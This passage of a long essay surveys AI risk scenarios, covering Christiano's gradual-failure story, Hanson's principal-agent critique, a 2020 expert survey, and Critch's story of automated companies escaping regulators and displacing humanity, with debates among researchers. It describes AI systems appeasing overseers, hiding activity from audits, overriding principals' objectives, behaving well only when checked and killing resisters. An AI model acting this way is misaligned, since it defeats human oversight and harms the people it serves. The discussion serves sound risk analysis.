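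Shah found this surprisingly similar to how he expected a failure with AI to happen. It shows that a people can lose control through trades that benefit each party at the time. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the British had the backing of an empire and the Māori had no part in shaping their aims. Developers do shape the aims of AI systems, and Ngo and Christiano disagree about how well they can do it.

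Clarke was unsure whether faster change would help. If climate change had struck more quickly, people might have acted sooner, but a danger that develops too fast gives no useful warning. On balance he suspected speed makes things worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

He was also unsure how bad the final state would be. It could range from slow human extinction to a world better than today's, in which people had corrected the proxies over time until they captured much of what matters. In the original comments, the researcher Jan Kulveit had suggested that the outcome might be good because human values may themselves be complicated combinations of easily measured goals. One commenter on the 2019 critique imagined people leading great lives without much say over the future. He mentioned this to about six others interested in AI safety, all of whom had pictured a world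 worse than the present one.

Clarke looked for guidance in real institutions that rely on proxy measures. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, influences officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was only about 40 per cent. Clarke thought CompStat might have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. The pressure on academics to publish also distorts research, but much important work still gets done. People eventually caught the tampering with CompStat figures, and Clarke feared that similar tampering by AI would be harder to detect.

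Clarke assumed that intent alignment had failed, but in a footnote he worried that the same thing could happen even if it had succeeded, and he left that question for later. Such an outcome seems possible because most of the factors he listed, namely competition, lobbying, ambiguity and lost skills, could keep perfectly obedient systems in place. The exception is opposition from the machines themselves, which requires them to want something their operators don't.

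### Hanson's argument from economics

Robin Hanson, the economist whose book had prompted Alexander's essay, thought Christiano had greatly exaggerated a familiar problem. Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Suppose a fund manager would do a job for $100,000 but collects $120,000 because the investor can't see how hard the manager works. The extra $20,000 is an agency rent. If the manager also picks worse investments than the investor would want, the shortfall is an agency failure.

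Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that the losses from delegating plausibly grow in proportion to how much people delegate. When people delegate twice as much and gain twice as much, they also lose twice as much, and remain better off. Christiano seemed to be saying that the losses would outgrow the gains until they amounted to an apocalypse. Hanson knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency to support this. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide what they know and do, when results are noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate, but not that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Many of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest losses.

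Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers, and suspected the opposite. He allowed that AI might be special, but thought that those who believed so should have to show it.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano about this, and he said that his story did not need unusually high rents. He compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. In this comparison, humans had been the only superpower, and ordinary rents would enrich a competitor.

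Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose AI systems have kept 1 per cent of all wealth through modest rents and humans own the other 99. Human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, and the AI systems, which invest better, achieve 15. The two shares are equal when

0.99 × 1.05ᵗ = 0.01 × 1.15ᵗ

which gives t ≈ 51 years. By then humans are about twelve times as rich as at the start, and half of everything belongs to machines. No single act of delegation went badly. The loss lies in what the machines later do with their wealth, and models of delegation don't cover that, just as they don't cover a manager who spends his bonus on a gun and shoots his employer.

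Carlier and Davidson also doubted that much could be learned from existing models about agents more capable than their principals. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal pays for lower carbon emissions without realising that one way to get them would kill everyone. This result follows so directly from assuming that the principal is unaware of the danger that economists have had little reason to study it.

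The models also generally assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argued that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. Hanson's young monarch is safe with brilliant ministers partly because other adults would stop them from stealing the treasury. Carlier and Davidson were less worried about this, because they expected people to stop using AI systems they could not hold to a bargain. A commenter objected that people might well keep using them if the losses were small and the benefits large, which is roughly what Part I describes.

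Hanson held to his position. He said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with the other side, and that anyone can criticize any theory's models as limited and sensitive to their assumptions. He thought a model of unaware principals, like the model of supply and demand, could be useful even if its conclusion was obvious.

His position is sound for single acts of delegation, and Christiano concedes this in his reply. But Christiano's argument holds only if AI systems earn rents and keep them, and economics doesn't guarantee either. Wei Dai asked why rival agents wouldn't underbid one another until the rents fell to zero. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition among them could be fierce. Carlier and Davidson then softened their claim that agents would inevitably extract rents, saying instead that existing theory is consistent with this. They also noted that a system can't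 save anything if its owner switches it off after each job. Hanson expected most of the wealth that AI produces to go to its owners rather than to the AI systems.

Experiments can at least show whether AI agents act against their principals. In 2023, S. Phelps and R. Ranson tested this with a simple online shopping task, in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives. GPT-4 also stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Two models and one task provide little evidence about whether the problem grows with capability, and both models are now several generations old.

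Hanson also said in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* (2019) that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, so most of the work could wait until people knew more. Part I is a difficult case for this policy, because the official figures would be at their best when the trouble was most serious.

### The survey of August 2020

By this time researchers had proposed so many scenarios that it was unclear which ones specialists considered likely. Clarke, Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Of these, 75 (56 per cent) replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide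 the probability among five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | What respondents read, in brief |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Several AIs accidentally learn to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
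| War | AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other". According to a preprint of the full results, the mean was 18 per cent for Part I and 16 per cent each for "Superintelligence" and Part II. Respondents were told to assume an AI catastrophe, so each figure is the probability of a scenario given that a catastrophe occurs. Someone who put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and Part I's share of that at 18 per cent, would give Part I a 1.8 per cent chance of happening.

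The scenarios had similar averages, but respondents disagreed a great deal. Sixty-four per cent of them gave at least three of the scenarios 10 per cent or less, yet every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers spanned between 15 and 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

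The figure for Part I is particularly hard to interpret. The question defined Part I as losing "some influence", which is less than losing control, and excluded any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part II also happened. Christiano had already told Shulman that he expected a robot takeover to follow Part I within about a year, so a respondent who agreed with him might have counted the whole sequence under another scenario.

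The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that it would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI could have prevented if anyone had built one. The organisers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but admitted that they should have told the respondents. They advised readers to take the results cautiously. The respondents had chosen to work on the risks of AI, so the survey records what that community thought in the summer of 2020, before Critch published his story. The options did not include a committee commanding an obedient superintelligence, though some people might have counted it as misuse.

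Later surveys have asked different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Among the safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, takeover by unaligned AI was the most common account of how a disaster might happen, though some emphasised extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked more than 270 experts from a much wider range of fields how severe and how likely various harms were. One contributor called the centralisation of power perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

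The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* provides the most recent figures. In February 2026 it polled 59 people who had attended a meeting on existential security. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance that humans would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The question combined the two outcomes, so the result does not show how likely respondents thought it was that people would survive without control. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, and had given them memos advocating those ideas before polling them. He guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking in the field.

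## 2021: Critch's story of automated companies that trade among themselves

Clarke had left open whether people could lose control in much the same way even if AI tried to do what its operators wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, Critch tells a story that bears on this question. Humanity dies out after a long series of business decisions, and no single person, company or AI system is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world instead of one dominating it.

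### From office software to extinction

The main version, 1a, begins with a new algorithm that can handle language and make plans. Technology companies use it to build "management assistants", programs that analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and settle some quarrels between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Companies have to adopt it because those that don't use it heavily fall behind.

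The most automated companies close deals faster, handle more of them and negotiate more inventively. Over time they form a small economy of their own, with companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and new "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. This economy, called the production web, can run without input from companies outside it. One company in the web develops a version of the software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

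Automated companies would prefer to deal with one another because a single company with human managers can hold up all the others. Suppose an order has to pass through five companies, and approval takes a day at a company with human managers and a minute at an automated one. Automating the first company cuts the total from five days to about four, but automating the last cuts it from about a day to five minutes. The other four therefore have a strong reason to replace the last company with human managers. The pressure is weaker where goods spend a week on a ship, because saving a day on paperwork then matters much less.

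For a while people do very well, because the production web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators try to find out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but learn little because there are no payments in ordinary money to trace.

Even the companies' worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A company that serves people supplies clean water because they need it, while one that appeases them does so to keep thirsty people from shutting down its factories. People get the same water either way, and they can see the difference only once they are no longer able to threaten the company.

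By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they can no longer stop the companies, because the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, until humans can't survive.

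### The same ending by other routes

In version 1b, software engineers lose their work before managers do. The first product is a coding assistant, and some companies use it to write software that negotiates for them. A company in the production web later builds the "manager-assistant", which decides what the web should build next and instructs the coding software.

In version 1c, the banks adapt, some by automating themselves to keep up with their customers. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why they spend it and how society will benefit. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone whose survival depends on them.

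Version 1c is a reply to readers who think the disaster in 1a came from one oversight, such as letting companies abandon ordinary bank accounts. In 1c, governments ask the right questions but still lose control, because being strict alone would put any country at too great a disadvantage. Critch argues that the production web escapes oversight as long as regulators and banks eventually fall behind, no matter how or when that happens.

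He also tells a fast version, 1d, in which the companies are autonomous programs that trade in a new digital currency. By day 150, these programs have deals with almost every major company. Within a year they are giving away 100,000 houses a day, and they give homeowners free cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. In the second year, three of the programs start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

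The retellings support the first half of the story better than the second. A reader who accepts all of them has good reason to think that businesses would automate by one route or another. That an automated economy would go on to destroy farmland and air is a separate claim, and each version covers it in only a few sentences. The slow versions share the same last paragraph, and 1d ends in almost the same words.

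### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still reaches the restaurant. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

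Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that it focuses on roles, such as producer and consumer, rather than particular companies. To understand such a failure, he would ask whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop behind it. A control loop corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. If a company loyally keeps its human managers, it becomes slower than its rivals and loses customers to them, so the economy as a whole stays as automated as before. Anyone who identifies the loop can predict that automation will continue, even without knowing which jobs will go first. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent with its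 own wishes.

The post's second example is the "flash war". Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and threaten total retaliation. In one version, the weapons fire automatically. In the other, human officers decide whether to fire, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions, so having humans make the decision doesn't help when their orders leave them no choice. Better detectors would make the war less likely, but each country would still use threats to deter the other's threats.

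Some of these processes protect people. Critch mentions high-reliability organisations, which have routines and control loops that keep them running. He also endorses a proposal for companies to compete to find ways to regulate AI, because such a market could keep pace with the technology.

### Two places to intervene

Critch explains the disaster in his story in two ways, and each explanation suggests a remedy. He thinks both explanations are correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. In the agent-focused explanation, many companies and AI systems each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible, so every one of them needs a preference against marginalising humans. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to produce more took control away from humans and then drove them extinct, so the remedy is to reduce that pressure and find more cooperative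 ways for companies to deal with one another.

The agent-focused remedy has to cover nearly every company. If a regulator shuts down one automated steelmaker, or its owners program it never to build on farmland, its customers can buy from a rival that faces no such restriction, and the production web keeps going. Critch therefore says that aligning or shutting down individual systems won't be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

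A company that required a human manager to approve every large contract would lose business to companies that didn't, but a law requiring this of all companies would avoid the problem. Economists use the term mechanism design for choosing the rules of an interaction so that the parties' own interests lead to a good result. Version 1c shows the limit of a national law, since companies can move to a country without one, and governments then compete with each other as the companies did.

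Critch considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary". He admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry, or what would convince companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative. He left solutions out of the post because he thought people should be able to acknowledge a problem before anyone can solve it.

### Why cheap goods would protect the companies in court

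Critch thinks suing a group of dominant companies would fail because American antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard. This standard is a test of whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for example through higher prices, lower output or worse quality.

Suppose an automated company sells refrigerators for $100, and its human-run competitors, which charged $800, all close. A prosecutor would have to show that buyers are worse off, and the company's lawyers would point to the price. The standard protects people as customers, so it doesn't cover what they have lost as citizens, which is the ability to do without the company or change how it behaves. The more cheaply the production web supplied people, the more they would come to depend on it, and the better it would look under this standard.

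But this argument applies only to antitrust law, which deals with competition. A company that poisons a river can still face a case under environmental law, however cheap its refrigerators are. Critch writes as if liability in general depended on the antitrust test. His story still works without this claim, because the damage to land and water becomes obvious only after people have lost the power to enforce a judgment. Before then, the companies mostly make people dependent on them, which is rarely illegal.

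### Warning signs in order

The post does not list warning signs, but the slow versions imply a sequence.

| What people could observe | Why they might not act |
|---|---|
| Software takes over most decisions at large companies, including some chief executives' | Profits rise |
| Companies lose business because humans still make their decisions | It looks like ordinary competition |
| Automated companies in basic industries trade more and more with one another | Customers still get cheap goods |
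| Whole workforces leave | The retirement packages are generous |
| Auditors cannot work out how companies produce or pay for things | Countries with strict rules fall behind |
| Board members cannot say whether their companies still serve people | Nobody can prove any harm |
| Governments conclude that a shutdown would cost people their basic needs | It is too late |

Several of these signs would also appear if automation were going well. Companies have long replaced workers with machines and lost business to faster rivals. Trade between companies isn't alarming in itself, since steel mills rarely sell to households. The sign most specific to Critch's story is a closed loop, in which companies make things for one another and less and less of the output reaches people. Statistics offices already publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, so economists could look for such a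 loop while companies still keep readable accounts.

Critch's story is easier to test than Christiano's, in which the AI systems corrupt the figures that people would use to check on them. The early steps in Critch's story happen openly, in contracts, payrolls and company accounts, and the records become unreadable only about halfway through. Before then, people could have all the evidence they need and still fail to agree that it is a reason to give up cheap goods.

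### The retelling with Stuart Russell

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the large-scale risks of AI by who is accountable for them. It uses the production web to illustrate "diffusion of responsibility", where nobody in particular is responsible for creating or deploying the technology. Its real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that they may not always be able to.

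It also gives several comparisons to make the idea of a threatening industry less strange. People built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and then must protect the trees to survive. Algal blooms live on sunlight and seawater, need nothing from humans, and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect.

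In the 2021 story, training had tuned the companies' software for productive business practices. In the new version, the software learns its goals by imitating human business leaders, and ends up with a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. Its goals are therefore closer to those of the people it replaces, though whether such companies would count as aligned is still open to dispute. Life also improves in almost every country at first, and some companies keep human workers on principle until cheaper competitors overtake them. The new version drops the antitrust argument, and audits fail simply because the companies leave no records that humans can easily read.

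Extinction is only one of the possible endings in this version. In the best case, people shut the production web down and then endure decades of economic disruption and poverty, and possibly famine. Otherwise they end up at war with the companies, or die out before they can organise a defence. In the earlier story people were unable to stop the companies, but here they face a terrible choice about when and how to do it. Stopping the companies does more harm with every year that people depend on them, so the warning signs are most useful early on, when they are least convincing.

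Critch and Russell propose that governments regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. Nobody can taste a trace of lead in a meal, but small amounts over many years can damage people's minds, so a regulator tests food. Similarly, no customer or company can see what the whole network of automated companies is doing. Auditing companies one at a time wouldn't reveal it either, so Critch and Russell call for institutions that monitor how computer systems interact across the world. These institutions would have to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call "the algorithmic economy", and look out for self-contained production webs. Governments could begin by making companies report their use of computing power, as they already report their use of money.

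### Critch's estimates, and a willing minority

Critch gave no probability for his story in 2021, but in October 2024 he put the chance that humanity fails to survive the development of AI at about 85 per cent. He gave 35 per cent to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board. He gave another 50 per cent to his 2021 story, now called "industrial dehumanization", in which people get past that first danger and then gradually cede the Earth to AI, until pollution, exhausted resources or war kills them. He placed most of that 50 per cent between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

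Critch counted the two dangers separately, so his figures imply that if humanity survives the arrival of AGI, it still has about a 77 per cent chance of dying out in the slower way (50 out of the remaining 65). His overall figure is far above the median of the safety leaders polled in February 2026, although their question also covered a permanent loss of power. Critch based his number on his own judgement rather than a model, and presented it as a forecast that he hoped people would change.

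Critch had also changed his account of why nobody stops the process. In 2021 he explained it by competition alone. By 2024 he expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity and to gain power from it until they too died. He called their attitude "successionism". Some would put their own goals first, some would think humanity deserved to end, and others would see AI systems as humanity's children or fall in love with them. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, felt this way. Those conversations were not a survey, and people at work may say things about extinction that they would never act on.

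This makes the story depend on particular people, although it was supposed to work whoever took part. It also makes the story depend less on faulty machines, since Critch points out that the AI systems could faithfully obey users who don't mind if humanity ends. Making the systems more obedient would not prevent that. One reader replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. If so, a small minority could succeed only while the others didn't notice what was happening or couldn't agree on a remedy.

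Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and would lobby for laws that do so. Critch has founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. Another reader asked how humans could keep such laws in place once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that to avoid extinction they have to keep some power, almost by definition. Healthcare is one place where they still have it, as the final customers. But that influence depends on patients being able to pay, directly or through their governments, and the production web would have put most of them out of work.

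*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), the latest retelling, describes how people could lose both economic and political power. It gives dates but no probabilities. In its scenario, language models handle routine business correspondence in many industries by 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and by 2028 or 2029 people are debating whether robots deserve moral rights, with many of the robots trained or told to argue that they do. Some countries let AI systems run for office, and some ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, leaving humans a minority of both customers and voters.

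This version includes some of what the 2021 endings left out. Farmland disappears because covering it with solar panels for machines pays better than growing food for people who have little to spend. This version also weakens the objection to Alexander's essay that rich human owners would always remain. Only a tiny number of people still matter economically as owners, and only where the law lets humans own machines smarter than themselves.

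Critch and Tsimerman classify the result as unintentional, because nobody involved aims to kill humanity and most people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy. But when some humans try to regain control by force, the machines kill them "as pests". At that point the machines are no longer just competing for land, and the story is hard to distinguish from an AI takeover.

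## 2021: would aligned companies behave this way?

In Critch and Tsimerman's retelling, machines kill the people who try to take back control. Some of the first readers of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* thought the machines in the original story had gone wrong long before anybody died. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy commented that the management software doesn't serve the goals of its users and owners. She called this ordinary misalignment and didn't see how it proved the need for a new kind of alignment research.

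Critch replied that he wanted more work in existing fields, such as how several learning systems behave together and how groups can make fair decisions, rather than a new kind of research. He also asked Kosoy whether she had inferred that the systems were misaligned from the bad ending or had a particular decision in mind. He offered to explain how a highly aligned system might have made any decision she named.

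Christiano agreed with Kosoy, though he admitted that the story describes few concrete decisions, which makes it hard to call any of them misaligned. So he asked about the decisions that Critch had left out.

### The missing dividends

An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. None of this hurts its shareholders. Suppose an automated steelmaker earns $10 billion in a year. Its AI chief executive can build more furnaces or pay the money to the owners, who can spend it on food. In Critch's story, all the money eventually goes to furnaces and the owners starve. Christiano wanted to know when and why an AI whose purpose is to benefit shareholders would make that choice.

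He accepted that competition makes companies produce and save a great deal, but thought this didn't settle what happens to the proceeds. Humans compete and trade too, and most of what they make ends up as things people want. He couldn't see why the result would be different if aligned AI systems did the trading. Critics raised much the same objection in 2025 against a more general version of the argument.

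The later parts of the story puzzled him even more. The board members can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it, but an aligned chief executive could explain this to them. Even if no company was getting what it wanted, an aligned one should welcome human help in avoiding an outcome that was catastrophic for the machines too. The machines also keep building factories and supplying electricity when farmland and oxygen run short, and aligned machines would presumably put as much effort into providing food and air.

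Another reader objected that even today, companies aim to raise the value of their shares rather than to benefit their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, by trapping them in a bad contract as customers, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. The objection weakens Christiano's comparison with today's economy, and it shows that an AI could serve a company faithfully and still fail all of the company's owners. But it doesn't help Critch show that aligned systems could cause the disaster, because an AI that made its owners richer on paper by poisoning them would not be aligned with them.

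### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch treated it as a matter of degree, because he expected researchers to find ways to increase it but not to perfect it. He then described how alignment might decline in a company.

At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly for what Critch calls "alignment check-ins", and the board's comments keep its decisions closer to what the board wants. The board then finds that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because the company has to keep up. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. By the time people run short of food,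 the companies are much less aligned with their boards' wishes, though each board has approved every step its own company took.

Christiano considered this a textbook case of misalignment. He wrote that making no progress on alignment and putting existing machine learning systems in charge would produce systems that keep their owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. In his view, an AI is clearly misaligned if it behaves well only when somebody can check and understands that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths. He was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but these systems knew of actions that would be much better for their owners and didn't care. Critch would have said "imperfectly aligned", but he was happy to call such companies misaligned.

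One commenter suspected that Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system probably starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If each check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, something is badly wrong with it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AI becomes more capable, while Critch expects them to stay easy but thinks competition will eventually leave no time even for a check-in that takes a couple of days.

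Critch also gave a numerical reason for not rounding "very well aligned" up to "aligned". One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

Whether this applies to AI depends on how errors combine. Suppose each decision has a 0.9999 chance of going right, and a company's AI makes a million decisions. The tiny number is then the chance that it never makes a mistake. It would make about 100 mistakes on average, and if each one delays a single delivery, the company will hardly notice, because the harm from such mistakes adds up rather than multiplies. The tiny number matters if a single mistake would ruin everything, as with a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

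Errors could also compound if each generation of AI designed the next and passed on 99.99 per cent of its alignment. About 99 per cent would be left after 100 generations, about 37 per cent after 10,000, and practically nothing after a million. But this assumes that nobody repairs the losses along the way. If each generation adds 0.01 percentage points of drift, and checks in each generation remove 1 per cent of all the drift so far, the drift levels off at about 1 percentage point and stays there even after a million generations, because the checks then remove as much as each generation adds. If the checks remove only 0.1 per cent, the drift levels off at about 10 points.

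Critch anticipated this reply. He said there might be a region around perfect alignment in which systems correct themselves, but he doubted that it was very wide. His multiplication can't show whether he is right, because it leaves out correction. His story about the boards is a better argument, because it includes correction, in the form of the check-ins, and competition leads the boards to cancel them.

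Christiano also saw a tension between Critch's story and his earlier argument that reliability is by far the most important factor when companies decide whether to adopt a technology. In the story, companies adopt less reliable systems because these can do more, and in the end the shareholders receive no profits. Critch explained that companies want enough reliability to pass some threshold, rather than as much as they can get. He expected most of them to ask whether a system was reliable enough to give its own stakeholders an advantage. A system could pass that test and still be far too unreliable for a world in which millions of such systems have to leave room for people. On this view, companies make a yes-or-no decision about whether to deploy systems that are aligned to varying degrees, and they set the bar too low.

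### The bargain that nobody makes

Critch admitted that he should have used the term "bargaining failure" more often in his story. He had thought it would be obvious that everyone ends up in a system that everyone dislikes. Some invented scores show how two obedient chief executives could cause this. Each score is the benefit to our board, and the rival's board faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
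|---|---|---|
| We keep check-ins | 3 | 0 |
| We drop check-ins | 4 | 1 |

Our board gains a point by dropping its check-ins whatever the rival does, so an AI that cares only about our board's score will recommend dropping them. The rival's AI gives the same advice. Both boards end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Making either AI more loyal to its own board wouldn't help, as long as the two boards can't make a deal.

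Kosoy answered that aligned AI systems could arrange the deal. If researchers had solved single-single alignment, people could ask their AI to design systems that cooperate. She added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative, even if they saw only a small chance that the others would do the same.

A small chance might be enough because of how the scores work out. Suppose our company adopts a rule to keep its check-ins if its rival has verifiably adopted the same rule, and to drop them otherwise. If the rival doesn't have the rule, our company drops its check-ins and scores what it would have scored anyway. If the rival does have it, both companies keep their check-ins and score 3 instead of 1. Apart from the expense of verification, then, the rule never lowers our company's score and sometimes raises it.

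Another reader described how this might happen. Several automated chief executives would independently realise where things were heading, take a plan to their boards, and then start negotiating with one another.

Critch thought such deals were possible. One of his research interests is open source game theory, which studies how programs should act when they can read one another's code. He gave blockchain technology as a modest existing example, because its "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, let people cooperate in a way that everyone can inspect. But he thought that people needed to invent more such methods, and that they would not do so in time without a deliberate effort.

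The two-company example hides other obstacles. Critch blamed antitrust law in passing for the boards' failure to agree, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could look like a cartel. If 99 of 100 companies sign, the last one can drop its check-ins and take their customers, so the others need a way to shut it out. Kosoy herself called it only "plausible" that solving single-single alignment would take care of cooperation, and wanted more research on the question.

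Another commenter tried to construct an example in which the machines are mostly aligned. Two AI systems each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. Both have been trained to play the best response to what the other does, and the only stable outcome is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. But the commenter doubted his own example, because an AI that chose its actions based on what a thoughtful human would approve of wouldn't fight such a contest. An AI that was bad at bargaining would also be bad at acquiring resources, so it might never become powerful enough to do the damage. He concluded that the story only works if the machines can bargain over some of their goals but not others.

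This is close to what Critch had in mind. He expected bargaining to succeed over simple goals, such as production, and fail over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Inside each company or country, the parts best at making deals would grow, and these would also be the parts that cared least about people. Christiano asked him for a concrete case, and argued that a company in the United States that gave its manufacturing secrets to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, and that selling them would also benefit the United States. So Christiano saw no reason why the two countries' manufacturers should cooperate better than the countries themselves. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. But two companies that cared about their shareholders could make the same agreement, so it gives no advantage to companies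 that don't care about theirs.

### Would governments notice in time?

Carl Shulman, who had questioned the ending of Christiano's 2019 story, thought that fairly good single-single alignment would also prevent the outcome in Critch's story. He argued that only a few parties would have to agree. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these powers' leaders that unregulated AI was about to kill everyone, including them.

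Shulman expected them to respond as they have to nuclear weapons rather than as they have to climate change, because they would be trying to prevent their own imminent deaths. He made an exception for a world in which AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. He also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if they had aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

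One commenter answered with a version of Critch's flash war in which nobody takes such a risk knowingly. Military leaders hand decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are competent. The systems sincerely advise their leaders to threaten instant retaliation, and both sides keep fighting until nothing is left to save. By Christiano's definition, these systems are intent-aligned but incompetent.

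Shulman found it implausible that leaders would give complete and irreversible control to such an incompetent system. If an AI was good enough for them to let it launch nuclear weapons, he didn't expect it to be terrible at forecasting the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see an AI outperform them at many other tasks and assume it was better at this one too, and because governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

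Critch gave two probabilities in his exchange with Shulman, though none in the post itself. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single AI power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years, which he credited to more open discussion among computer scientists and to pressure from governments to regulate the technology industry. By October 2024 he was much more pessimistic.

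### What it costs to look after people

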